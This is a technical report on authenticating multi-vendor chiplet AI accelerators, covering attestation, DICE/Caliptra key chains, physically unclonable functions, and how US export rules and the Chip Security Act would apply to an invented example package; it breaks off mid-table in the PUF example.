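# Verifying and Authenticating AI Chips Assembled from Several Vendors' Chiplets

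## AI accelerators made of chiplets, and the basics of proving what a chip is

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, especially the multiplication of large matrices. Data centres install thousands of them to train and run AI models. A conventional processor has all its circuits on one die, a single rectangle of silicon. Accelerator designers now often divide the circuits among several dies, called chiplets, and mount them close together in one package, the finished component that goes onto a circuit board. *Chiplets past, present, and future* (Rubin, 2026) defines a chiplet as a small, modular integrated circuit with a specific function, which a designer combines with other chiplets to make a more complex component.

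The dies in a package can come from different companies, and two packages that look alike from outside may hold different dies. This matters to anyone who has to establish what an accelerator is, such as a cloud customer renting it or an official deciding whether it can be exported. There are working methods for proving a chip's identity over a network, but in their simplest form they assume one chip with one maker.

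### What the package holds and who makes it

One reason to split a chip is that the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a single die. Marvell, a US chip designer, offers makers of custom accelerators a package with 1,390 square millimetres of silicon and four memory stacks. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Marvell delivers advanced packaging platform for custom AI accelerators*, this allows designs 2.8 times larger than the largest possible single chip. Cost is another reason. A manufacturing defect can ruin a whole die, so smaller dies waste less silicon, and a company can use one proven die in several products.

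Chiplets usually communicate through an interposer, a layer beneath them with much finer wiring than a circuit board has. A passive interposer contains only wiring. An active interposer also contains logic, such as routers that pass messages between chiplets. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) note in *2.5D Root of Trust* that manufacturers typically make active interposers with older and cheaper processes, at 65 or 90 nanometres. Engineers call placing chiplets side by side on an interposer 2.5D integration, and Beica (2026) describes it as the main form of today's packages of separately manufactured components.

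Some packages don't use a full interposer. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the package substrate only where two dies need dense connections, as Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* explains. Such a package has no single layer of silicon beneath all its dies, which leaves fewer places for shared security circuits.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die that handles the connection to the processor. Accelerator companies usually buy these stacks from a separate memory maker. A single stack can also combine one company's memory with another's control logic. NVIDIA, for example, has announced NVHBM, which moves the memory controller from the compute die into the base die of the stack. NVIDIA designs the controller, and several memory makers are to sell the stacks.

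Several companies handle a chiplet before it reaches the user. The designer sends the circuit layout to a foundry, which makes the silicon. A packager mounts the dies on the interposer and closes the package. The integrator specifies the package, buys the chiplets and sells the result, sometimes through resellers. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) presents a threat model, which lists what each party could do wrong but does not estimate how often anyone does it. A foundry can make more dies than the designer ordered, or alter the layout. A chiplet vendor can deliver counterfeit or used parts. The packager can tamper with the wiring, the integrator can misuse authentication data, and a user can change the configuration after installation. The integrator also cannot modify the chiplets it buys, so it cannot use many of the protections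 that a company would build into its own single chip.

### How many vendors share a package today

Few AI accelerators combine chiplets from different vendors, apart from memory. All the chiplets in a given package except the HBM come from one company, which "controls everything", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play*. Williams and colleagues similarly report that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in existing 2.5D systems and a second company manufactures them. Chiplets themselves are now common, and AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA all have products that use them, but the open mixing of vendors has yet to arrive.

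The Dutch company Axelera AI has announced Titania, an accelerator that fits the prevailing pattern. ServerNews' *На замену NVIDIA RTX6000* reports that each module holds two chiplets with 32 AI cores apiece and 128 gigabytes of LPDDR6 memory, which is cheaper than HBM. Axelera plans to start series production in the third quarter of 2027. Anyone verifying the module would deal with one designer for all the compute.

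Amazon's Trainium4 may go further. Amazon designs its accelerators in its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and NVIDIA has announced that Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies' processors use NVIDIA's fast links between chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* reports a plan to integrate NVLink Fusion chiplets into future Amazon racks and chip designs, but it also describes the product as a block of circuitry that NVIDIA sells for use in other chips. A separate chiplet would put a die that Amazon did not design into Amazon's package, whereas a block inside Amazon's own die would leave an outside verifier with a single designer to consider.

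The clearest multi-vendor plan for AI comes from Arm, which licenses processor designs. Its Project Leapfrog is to combine a 64-core processor chiplet from ADTechnology, an accelerator chiplet from the Korean firm Rebellions, a third chiplet that links the two, and HBM, with Samsung Foundry as manufacturer. Arm, which has a stake in the project, estimates an efficiency advantage of two to three times on large language models.

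The industry hopes for a market where integrators can pick chiplets from many vendors' catalogues. The Open Compute Project (2025), a nonprofit that coordinates data-centre hardware designs, has run a catalogue of chiplets, tools and services since 2024, and the leaders of its chiplet group described the technology as "poised to move" from closed ecosystems to open ones. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* calls the open marketplace "a multi-year journey" and lists incompatible standards and testing bottlenecks among the barriers. Intel would profit from such a market, so it has little reason to exaggerate the delay.

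Chiplet standards are arriving one part at a time. A common system architecture took effect in February 2026, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that the design-tool company Synopsys still wants standards for chiplet identity and provenance, root-of-trust architectures and key management. According to Electronic Design's *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit* (2026), the work on security and manageability will take place in the next few years.

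Some of that work appeared on 12 November 2026 in version 4.0 of UCIe, the most prominent standard for links between chiplets. The new version adds a trusted way to report the state of chiplets "potentially from different vendors" (press release reproduced in TechPowerUp, *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*). It also defines a link to a separate memory-control chiplet, which one supplier could sell to several processor companies. Peddie (2026), in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*, observes that the consortium behind the standard has more than 150 members but sells no processors, so its influence depends on what its members build into the products they ship.

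### An invented package

No open multi-vendor accelerator offers a complete public example, so the example used throughout is invented. No real product has this make-up, although Project Leapfrog is close in outline.

| Part | Number | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplet, 80 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second | 4 | Vendor A |
| Input/output and network chiplet | 1 | Vendor B |
| HBM stack | 6 | Vendor C |
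| Interposer | 1 | Vendor D |
| Assembly of the package | – | Packager E |
| Specification and sale | – | Integrator F |

"Dense" means that the rate counts every multiplication. Some chips can skip zeros, which roughly doubles the advertised rate. The four compute chiplets reach 4 × 80 = 320 trillion operations a second, and a sister product with two would reach 160 trillion. Export rules depend partly on computing rate, so whether F may ship the package can depend on how many of A's chiplets it contains.

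### What "reconfigurable" can mean

The word covers four different things in the chiplet literature, and they leave different traces for a verifier.

**Product variants.** F designs one base and sells it in several versions, say with four compute chiplets or with two. Arm says its partners derive custom products for specific markets from a standard base, which spreads the cost of the compute die. The variant is fixed once E has assembled the package, and a verifier needs to know which variant it is checking.

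**Programmable logic.** Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips with circuits whose function depends on a file that the owner loads. As of August 2026, AMD (2026) lists devices with UCIe links in its programmable Versal line, and Converge Digest reports a proof of concept by Intel and QuickLogic for FPGA chiplets. A package containing such a chiplet can do different work from one day to the next with the same silicon. Researchers also want to make interposers whose wiring routes an owner could change after manufacture. Tashdid and colleagues say that this remains research and that most interposers still use fixed metal wiring.

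**Functions controlled by firmware or fuses.** A could make every compute chiplet alike, then use fuses or firmware to switch off half the arithmetic units in some of them. A fuse is a tiny link that the maker burns through once, permanently if the design is sound, while a firmware setting can be reversed by an update. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some chip firms already sell "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely.

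In **physical rework**, somebody with the right equipment opens a package after sale and removes, replaces or adds a die. The work is slow and ruins some of the parts, but it leaves the remaining chiplets' firmware unchanged, so a check of firmware alone would miss it.

### One challenge and one reply

Attestation is the standard way to prove over a network what a chip is. The device signs a statement about its identity and state. Attestation relies on a few cryptographic tools.

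A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one bit of the file produces a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash of a chiplet's firmware, which security engineers call a measurement, can therefore be used to identify that firmware.

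A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The device uses the private key, which never leaves it, to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but cannot produce a new one or compute the private key in any realistic time. In symbols, the signature on a message *x* is *s* = Sign(*private key*, *x*), and Verify(*public key*, *x*, *s*) succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *x* has not changed since.

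A verifier cannot tell from a public key alone whose it is. For each chiplet, vendor A therefore uses its private key to sign a short document, called a certificate, stating that the chiplet's public key belongs to a genuine A chiplet of a certain model. This assurance is called an endorsement. The verifier then needs to know only A's public key in advance, instead of a separate key for every chiplet A has made.

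Suppose now that a verifier wants to check one of A's compute chiplets.

1. In the factory, the chiplet receives or generates its key pair, and A issues the certificate.
2. Each time the chiplet starts, a small piece of unalterable code hashes the firmware before running it. It stores the result, the measurement *m*, where later software cannot overwrite it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce *n*, a fresh random number that it has never used before.
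4. The chiplet joins the two into one message, computes *s* = Sign(*private key*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by", and returns *m*, *s* and the certificate.
5. The verifier checks the certificate with A's public key and takes the chiplet's public key from it. With that key it checks *s* against the nonce it has just sent and the measurement it has received. Finally it compares *m* with its reference value, the hash of the firmware it considers acceptable.

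A counterfeit chiplet fails the certificate check because it has no private key that A has vouched for. A recording of yesterday's reply fails because it contains yesterday's nonce. Altered firmware produces a measurement that does not match the reference value. But if an attacker has extracted the private key, or if the start-up code hashes one file and runs another, every check succeeds and the verifier does not detect the problem. The key storage and the start-up code belong to the root of trust, which the verifier has to assume works correctly because all the other checks depend on it.

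The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that publishes many of the standards for this procedure, also describes it in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The group adds that the verifier must be able to grant or withhold something, such as access to a network or a workload. A verifier that only writes results to a log nobody reads has no effect on security. A single false failure can also cause hardware worth millions to be rejected.

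### Who wants proof, and of what

Buyers have the most immediate use for it. Cloud customers now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running their sensitive workloads are genuine, according to the Trusted Computing Group, and checking the serial number can confirm that they are getting the physical machine they were promised. A buyer of F's package would also want to know that all four compute chiplets and all six memory stacks are new parts from the stated vendors.

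CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither chip exporters nor the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way to know who holds AI chips after export. In one case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China. An inspection before the chips left would have found genuine chips in the declared place. CNAS also lists verifying future international agreements as a possible use of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip so that others can check or enforce a rule about it. Verification would probably be hardest under such an agreement, because a state would own the hardware.

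The buyer of a chip wants the check to work, and in most cases so does its vendor. But an exporter or inspector may be dealing with an owner who wants to defeat the check and has physical access to the package and months to work on it. CNAS warns that designers of commercial mechanisms do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Combining several vendors' chiplets in one package creates a further problem that even perfect cryptography on every chiplet would not solve, because the exchange described above proves something about only one die. Suppose F declares the version with two compute chiplets, which performs 160 trillion operations a second, but ships the version with four. The verifier challenges the two chiplets on F's list. Both hold genuine keys, run approved firmware, and reply correctly, even though the package has twice the declared computing rate.

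Other discrepancies are similar. E could recover a chiplet from a scrapped board and fit it, and its certificate would still pass the check because A did make it. A foundry's surplus dies would be physically identical to the ones A ordered, so whether they passed would depend on who controls the step at which A issues certificates. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) lists cloning, overproduction and chiplet substitution among the threats of assembly from several vendors. Of these, a check of keys alone would catch only some clones.

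One response is to have one chiplet guard the others. Williams and colleagues object that such a chiplet can monitor only what the network inside the package delivers to it, and that another vendor may have designed that network. They propose moving the guard into a trusted active interposer, which would raise the question of who vouches for D. Tashdid and colleagues attempt less, treating each chiplet as a closed box with an identity and not verifying what happens inside it. Per-chiplet attestation is still useful, since a verifier can hardly judge the whole package without it. But a verifier who relies on F for the list of chiplets will never send a challenge to the two that F left off.

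## Turning a rule about AI chips into claims that can be checked

To check whether a chip complies with a rule, a verifier first has to break the rule down into factual claims that evidence could contradict. For a package of chiplets, four claims cover most of what current rules and proposals require: the parts are genuine, the package has the stated composition, it is in the stated place, and its owner uses it within stated limits.

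*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the checks on exported chips into location, end user and end use. These checks start from a unit with a serial number, which works well for one company's product. When a package contains dies from several companies, the verifier has to determine what the unit contains before its serial number is much use.

### What evidence each claim needs

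For the parts to count as genuine, every die should pass its own attestation check, and its maker should have issued no more endorsements than the number of dies it ordered. Accepting a die that nobody has vouched for is the error to avoid, and it harms the buyer directly. An export official has less reason to worry about it, because smugglers want genuine chips, which would all pass even a flawless authenticity check.

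Composition is harder to verify because the claim is also that the package holds no compute beyond the listed dies. Signatures from those dies cannot establish this, but the packager's assembly record could, if the verifier trusts the packager. So could X-raying the finished package or taking apart a few samples from each batch. Missing a chiplet is much worse than counting one too many, which may lead F to apply for a licence it did not need. A missed chiplet can let a controlled product leave without a licence, and nobody then has a reason to look again.

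Verifying a claim about a chip's location requires linking the observation both to a place and to the licensed package. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which the link to the package was weak. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of staging non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. An inspector who only read the stickers would have been in the right building but looking at replicas. The paper therefore advises inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

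Who holds a chip matters as well as where it is. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, covers a licence requirement for advanced chips that applies to any firm whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. A package could therefore stay in the same Malaysian data centre but pass to an owner who would have needed a licence to receive it.

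Claims about how chips are used have the least developed evidence. A verifier would need a record of the work done, such as a cloud provider's logs or a count kept by the hardware, and some assurance that unreported machines did no additional work. The verifier could miss a prohibited training run, or falsely accuse a lawful customer, who may then have to reveal confidential work to clear it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them.

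This claim recently gained legal force in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 about Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator can now need a licence when it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. In such a case, the package has not moved or changed, and only the fourth claim has become false.

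None of the four claims requires perfect evidence. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. For treaties, Ansari proposes the standard used in nuclear inspections, which is that tampering should leave detectable traces even if nobody can prevent it. Treaties are still the more demanding case because the mechanisms they would depend on most, such as trustworthy on-chip counting of operations, are the least mature.

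### How US rules measure a package

In US export law the composition claim turns mainly on two numbers. BIS lists controlled goods under classification numbers, and number 3A090 covers advanced computing chips and HBM. The first number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units in the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. On data sheets, each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which explains the 2 in the formula. An advertised rate already includes that 2, so 80 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second gives 80 × 16 = 1,280. If the same chiplet performs 160 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the result is also 160 × 8 = 1,280. When the results differ, the highest one counts, so a designer can't lower the figure by choosing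 which precision to quote.

The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries adopted at about 16 nanometres. BIS introduced the measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using a larger number of small, dense chips.

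| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For chips below 4,800, these paragraphs apply only to products that a company designs or markets for data centres, as F does. An exporter can notify BIS instead of obtaining a licence for some chips under paragraph .b, but not for data-centre chips under paragraph .a.

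One of A's compute chiplets has a TPP of 1,280. This is below every threshold in the table whatever the chiplet's density, because the density measure applies only from a TPP of 1,600. The regulations treat two or more dies bonded to a common substrate as a single multichip integrated circuit, whose TPP is the sum over its dies. F's full package therefore has a TPP of 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 and falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of the two paragraphs. Until E bonds them together, the four chiplets are separate items outside both paragraphs, although they may still need a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used.

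The version with two compute chiplets has a TPP of 2,560, so its classification depends on its density. Suppose each compute chiplet measures 200 square millimetres, B's input/output chiplet measures 100, and B uses non-planar transistors. The density is 2,560 ÷ 500 = 5.12, which puts the package under paragraph .b. If B moves its chiplet to an older planar process, that die's area no longer counts, so the density rises to 2,560 ÷ 400 = 6.4 and the package falls under paragraph .a. B's manufacturing choice can therefore change the legal status of F's product, even though B's chiplet does no AI computing. In this case, a verifier would need a trustworthy statement of each logic die's area and process, as well as a certificate naming each chiplet's model.

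A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, controls HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack. A typical HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or 7.4 per square millimetre, so C's stacks are controlled when C ships them separately. But 3A090.c excludes memory that shares a package with logic if the package's main function is processing. Assembly therefore brings A's dies under a control that did not apply to them before, while C's stacks are no longer covered by 3A090.c and take on the status of the whole package.

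Memory also affects whether the US is likely to grant a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. F's package easily meets the first condition. With six HBM3 stacks, its bandwidth is 6 × 819 = 4,914 gigabytes a second, which meets the second. With six newer stacks at 1,200 each, its bandwidth rises to 7,200 and it fails the second condition, although its compute is the same.

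The Federal Register text of this rule also requires a qualified third-party laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. This checks the product's composition indirectly, by measuring what it can do. It could catch F declaring two compute chiplets but shipping four, if all four were active during the test. If firmware had disabled two of them and could re-enable them later, a speed measurement alone would match the declaration.

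### When the foundry cannot see the package

Huawei's Ascend accelerators show what can happen when companies do not know where the parts they make will end up. The United States has restricted foundries from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

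The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million such dies and that Huawei had them. The Ascend 910C uses two per package, so two million would be enough for about a million packages before losses in assembly. TechInsights later opened samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies beside older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled memory before the US control on HBM took effect at the end of 2024.

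Authenticating the parts would not have exposed any of this, because TSMC's dies and the memory were genuine. The foundry lacked reliable knowledge of the final package and its owner. In April 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described a related route, in which HBM reached China inside packages with a cheap logic die and weak solder, so that a recipient could easily remove the stacks. If that account is right, somebody used the exclusion for packaged memory to ship memory that was meant to be removed.

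BIS responded to the Ascend discovery in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers. When one of them exports a logic die made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the die belongs under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. This reverses the usual burden, since the exporter now has to show that the die is harmless. The rule offers three ways to do so:

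- The designer of the chip is one that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as authorised under the rule's conditions.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the same count. For packages without HBM, the rule raises the ceiling to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

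The rule uses an estimated transistor count, which is each die's area multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, added up over the dies in the package. Suppose A's chiplet has an area of 200 square millimetres and its process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, for a total of 20 billion. The foundry looking at that die alone would see a figure below the ceiling. The two compute chiplets of F's smaller version already bring the total to 40 billion, and the four of the larger version to 80 billion. Neither version could use the second or third route, so the exporter would depend on the designer's standing. Overturning the presumption only means that the real TPP and density decide the classification, so the product isn't automatically exempt.

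The estimate is crude, but a foundry can make it without learning what the circuit does, and it focuses on the finished package, where the computing power is combined. However, it depends on the packager reporting accurately. If E reports one compute chiplet but bonds four, the foundry will reach the wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct. The rule also does not require tracking the package after delivery.

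The foundry rule took effect in January 2025. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure from the same week in January that would have required licences worldwide. The announcement did not affect the foundry rule, but it caused confusion about older requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the 2023 licence requirement based on a buyer's parent company still applies. The foundry rule as published gave many designers in allied countries only transitional status, until April 2026, so a designer that qualified in 2025 may since have had to apply for approval.

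### The Chip Security Act

The rules so far mostly concern which chips may be exported, and to whom. The Chip Security Act would require a way to find out whether an exported chip has since gone somewhere it isn't allowed. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

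Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment in June, but the bill the House passed had no comparable chip provisions, Kasanmascheff reports. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the Act as part of the Senate's version of the bill, but Kasanmascheff still called the Senate's chip restrictions a proposed amendment.

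Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final package, which removed the last obstacle in the negotiations. The same people said that the bills had changed very little. The Act was therefore likely to become law in early December 2026, but the negotiators had not released the final text, and the defence bill still had to pass.

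The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether the product has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". The definition is broad enough to include methods with no electronics at all:

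- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the products are accounted for;
- a location check in which the chip answers a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that no diversion has occurred.

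Commerce could not use the Act to require a remote off-switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It therefore could not order chiplet makers to add a new identity circuit for locating packages, and would have to use the keys and firmware the products already have.

The June text is weaker than the committee's version in at least two places. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that includes a duty to report failed checks. The June text replaced the first phrase with a requirement for consistency with the department's own recommendations, and it says only that the final rule "may" include the reporting duty. Which wording the negotiators chose will matter a good deal for whether failed checks are reported.

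Accounts of the bill differ on who would have to act. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by Congress's budget office, refers to exporters, while FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement, refers to chip manufacturers. Huizenga's text attaches the requirement to the exported product without naming a responsible company. Under the bill, the Secretary must seek comments on guidance about "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". The only clear exemption is for companies that fabricate covered products without designing them.

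In the invented package, this seems to put the duty on integrator F, which designs the product and would often export it. The foundry that makes A's dies would be exempt. The text doesn't define "fabricates", but if the term includes assembly, packager E would probably be exempt too. If a reseller exports the product, it might have to guarantee a mechanism that only F or A can operate. The Secretary may request information from anyone involved in design, manufacture or sale, so any of the six companies could have to supply it. CBO expects answering these requests to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal mandate on business counts as large.

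The definitions give an odd result for separate chiplets. The text covers products under 3A090 without distinguishing between its paragraphs. Read literally, it would require a security mechanism on C's memory stacks when C exports them for data-centre use, although these stacks, which fall under paragraph .c, cannot answer a landmark server. It would not require one on A's compute chiplets, which have a TPP of 1,280, unless Commerce treated them as "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to covered products. The Secretary can adjust the definition, and would probably have to.

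The bill also barely addresses what a product contains. It tests whether the product has gone to the wrong place, but does not require anyone to check that it still contains what F sold. The reporting rule may cover evidence of tampering, but someone would have to notice the tampering first. If a workshop removed two of the four compute chiplets and sent them to China, the remaining two could keep responding to the landmark server from the approved address.

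## Giving each chiplet an identity that is hard to copy

To prove its identity, a die needs a secret that it can use in a reply without revealing it, or a physical trait that no other die shares. A printed or stored serial number is not enough, because anyone who has read it can repeat it. The four main options are a key that factory equipment writes into the die, a key that the die generates itself, a key that it derives from its own manufacturing irregularities, and a fingerprint that software measures by running on the die.

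Accelerators from a single designer already use stored keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto each GPU, which a root of trust on the same die uses to establish the GPU's identity.

### Keys written or generated in the factory

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that designers can build into data-centre chips. It should take up less than one square millimetre, or under half a percent of one of A's compute chiplets. The chip computes its keys from a device secret, a 384-bit random number held in fuses.

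A hardware security module, a hardened computer for storing and using keys, can generate the secret outside the chiplet, and the factory's production line then burns it into the chiplet's fuses. The chiplet computes its key pair and puts the public key in a certificate request. A second hardware security module, acting for A, signs the certificate. The certificate's signature can go in other fuses and the rest of its text in the firmware image.

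The injection equipment handles the secret, so a dishonest operator might keep a copy. CHIPS Alliance also asks vendors to consider whether the equipment could give several dies the same secret. Each of those dies would pass the signature check, and a verifier could not tell from one reply that the others existed. Caliptra scrambles the fuse contents with another key built into the circuit, so a list of fuse values isn't enough to impersonate a die. But every die of that design contains the same circuit key, and the alliance expects such keys to lose all their value within several quarters.

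Generating the secret on the die avoids handing it to outside equipment:

1. The production line puts the chiplet into its manufacturing state and sets a request bit.
2. At power-up, the chiplet's unalterable start-up code checks both settings and reads a random value from a generator on the die.
3. The start-up code writes the value to the fuse controller and signals that it has finished.
4. The line runs the fuse-burning procedure, for which it does not need to know the value.
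5. The chiplet computes its key pair and requests a certificate as before.

Nobody outside the die has to learn the secret, but a faulty generator could still give two dies the same one. An attacker on the production line could also replace the chiplet's certificate request with their own, and A would then endorse the attacker's key. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests, but the specification leaves the factory's operational security to the vendor. Caliptra also lets the chiplet combine its own random value with one from the factory. If it combines them well, an attacker would have to know or predict both.

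### From device secret to certificate chain

A key computed from the device secret alone would identify the chiplet but carry no information about its firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a small mechanism that runs whenever the chip resets, links the chiplet's identity to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group sets out the requirements for DICE in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Below, *U* is the device secret, *L* is the first layer of firmware and H is a hash function.

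1. After a reset, DICE runs before *L* and has exclusive access to *U*.
2. It computes H(*L*), the measurement of the first layer.
3. It computes *C* = HMAC(*U*, H(*L*)). HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key, here *U*, and nobody can feasibly work back from *C* to *U*. The standard also permits the plain hash H(*U* ‖ H(*L*)), which gives *U* less protection.
4. It erases all traces of *U* from memory, blocks further access to it, and starts *L*, passing it *C*.

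The standard calls *C* the compound device identifier. Caliptra builds a chain of certificates with a more elaborate version of this scheme. For one of A's chiplets, A signs the certificate of a permanent identity key computed from *U*. That key signs the certificate of a second identity key, which can also depend on a random value added by the owner. The second identity key signs the certificate of a key tied to the first firmware layer, and that key signs the certificate of a key tied to the main firmware. The certificates for the two firmware keys include the measurements. A verifier who starts with A's public key can follow the signatures down to the key that signed its nonce.

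If malware replaces *L* with *L′*, the chip computes HMAC(*U*, H(*L′*)), which is unrelated to the old *C*, so the malware cannot get the old firmware's key. The new certificate also contains H(*L′*), which does not match the verifier's reference value. A legitimate security patch also changes *C*, but the permanent identity key stays the same and the chip can issue itself a new certificate chain without returning to the factory.

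DICE does not measure itself. Some versions let the manufacturer update the engine, and such an update does not normally change *C*, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer's update process. The standard also allows for the manufacturer or owner to know *U*. Anyone who knows *U* can calculate all the keys that depend only on *U* and known firmware, and make an ordinary computer reply as if it were the chip.

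Caliptra's owner-added value partly addresses this. Each device has two 16-byte fuse slots, which a new owner can fill during installation. Someone who stole *U* earlier cannot derive the resulting key unless they can impersonate the chip during installation. This helps a cloud company that distrusts the supply chain, but it helps an export official who distrusts the cloud company only if F or another party fills the slots and registers the new key before shipment.

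### When the owner has a laboratory

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with physical access and laboratory equipment could extract the stored keys. Citing NVIDIA's own white paper, they say that its confidential-computing system is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim only that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect whether anyone meaningfully modified the hardware during shipping.

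CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the package from its threat model for Caliptra. It includes physical attacks that leave the package closed, but it strongly recommends countermeasures rather than requiring them. It also wants reading the secret in the fuses to require enough damage to make the part useless.

If extracting a key destroyed the chip, that would stop some kinds of cheating better than others. A smuggler who destroys a chip to get its key can pretend that the chip is still in Malaysia, but no longer has a working chip to send to China. The key is more useful to a counterfeiter, who can use it to pass off one unendorsed die as genuine. Extraction that leaves the chip working is much worse, because the owner can keep the key in the approved building and move the chip.

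Destroying one die in a package of chiplets may cost relatively little. If a verifier identifies F's package only by B's input/output chiplet, a workshop could sacrifice that chiplet, keep the four valuable compute chiplets and fit a replacement. Giving every compute chiplet its own key would make this more expensive, because the workshop would have to destroy the parts it wants to keep. Enclosures that react to being opened could add another barrier.

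### Keys from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret while the chip is off. One common type uses memory cells that each start up as 0 or 1. Tiny manufacturing differences bias each cell toward one value, so the pattern differs from die to die. But some cells are only weakly biased and change value between starts. A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs error correction.

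The example below uses a three-bit key and five cells for each key bit. During enrolment, the chip picks a random key, repeats each bit five times, and compares the result with its cell values. It stores a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. This record is called helper data. When the chip starts up later, it compares its new cell values with the helper data in the same way, then takes a majority vote among the five results for each key bit to recover it.

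| Step | Key bit 1 | Key bit 2 | Key bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
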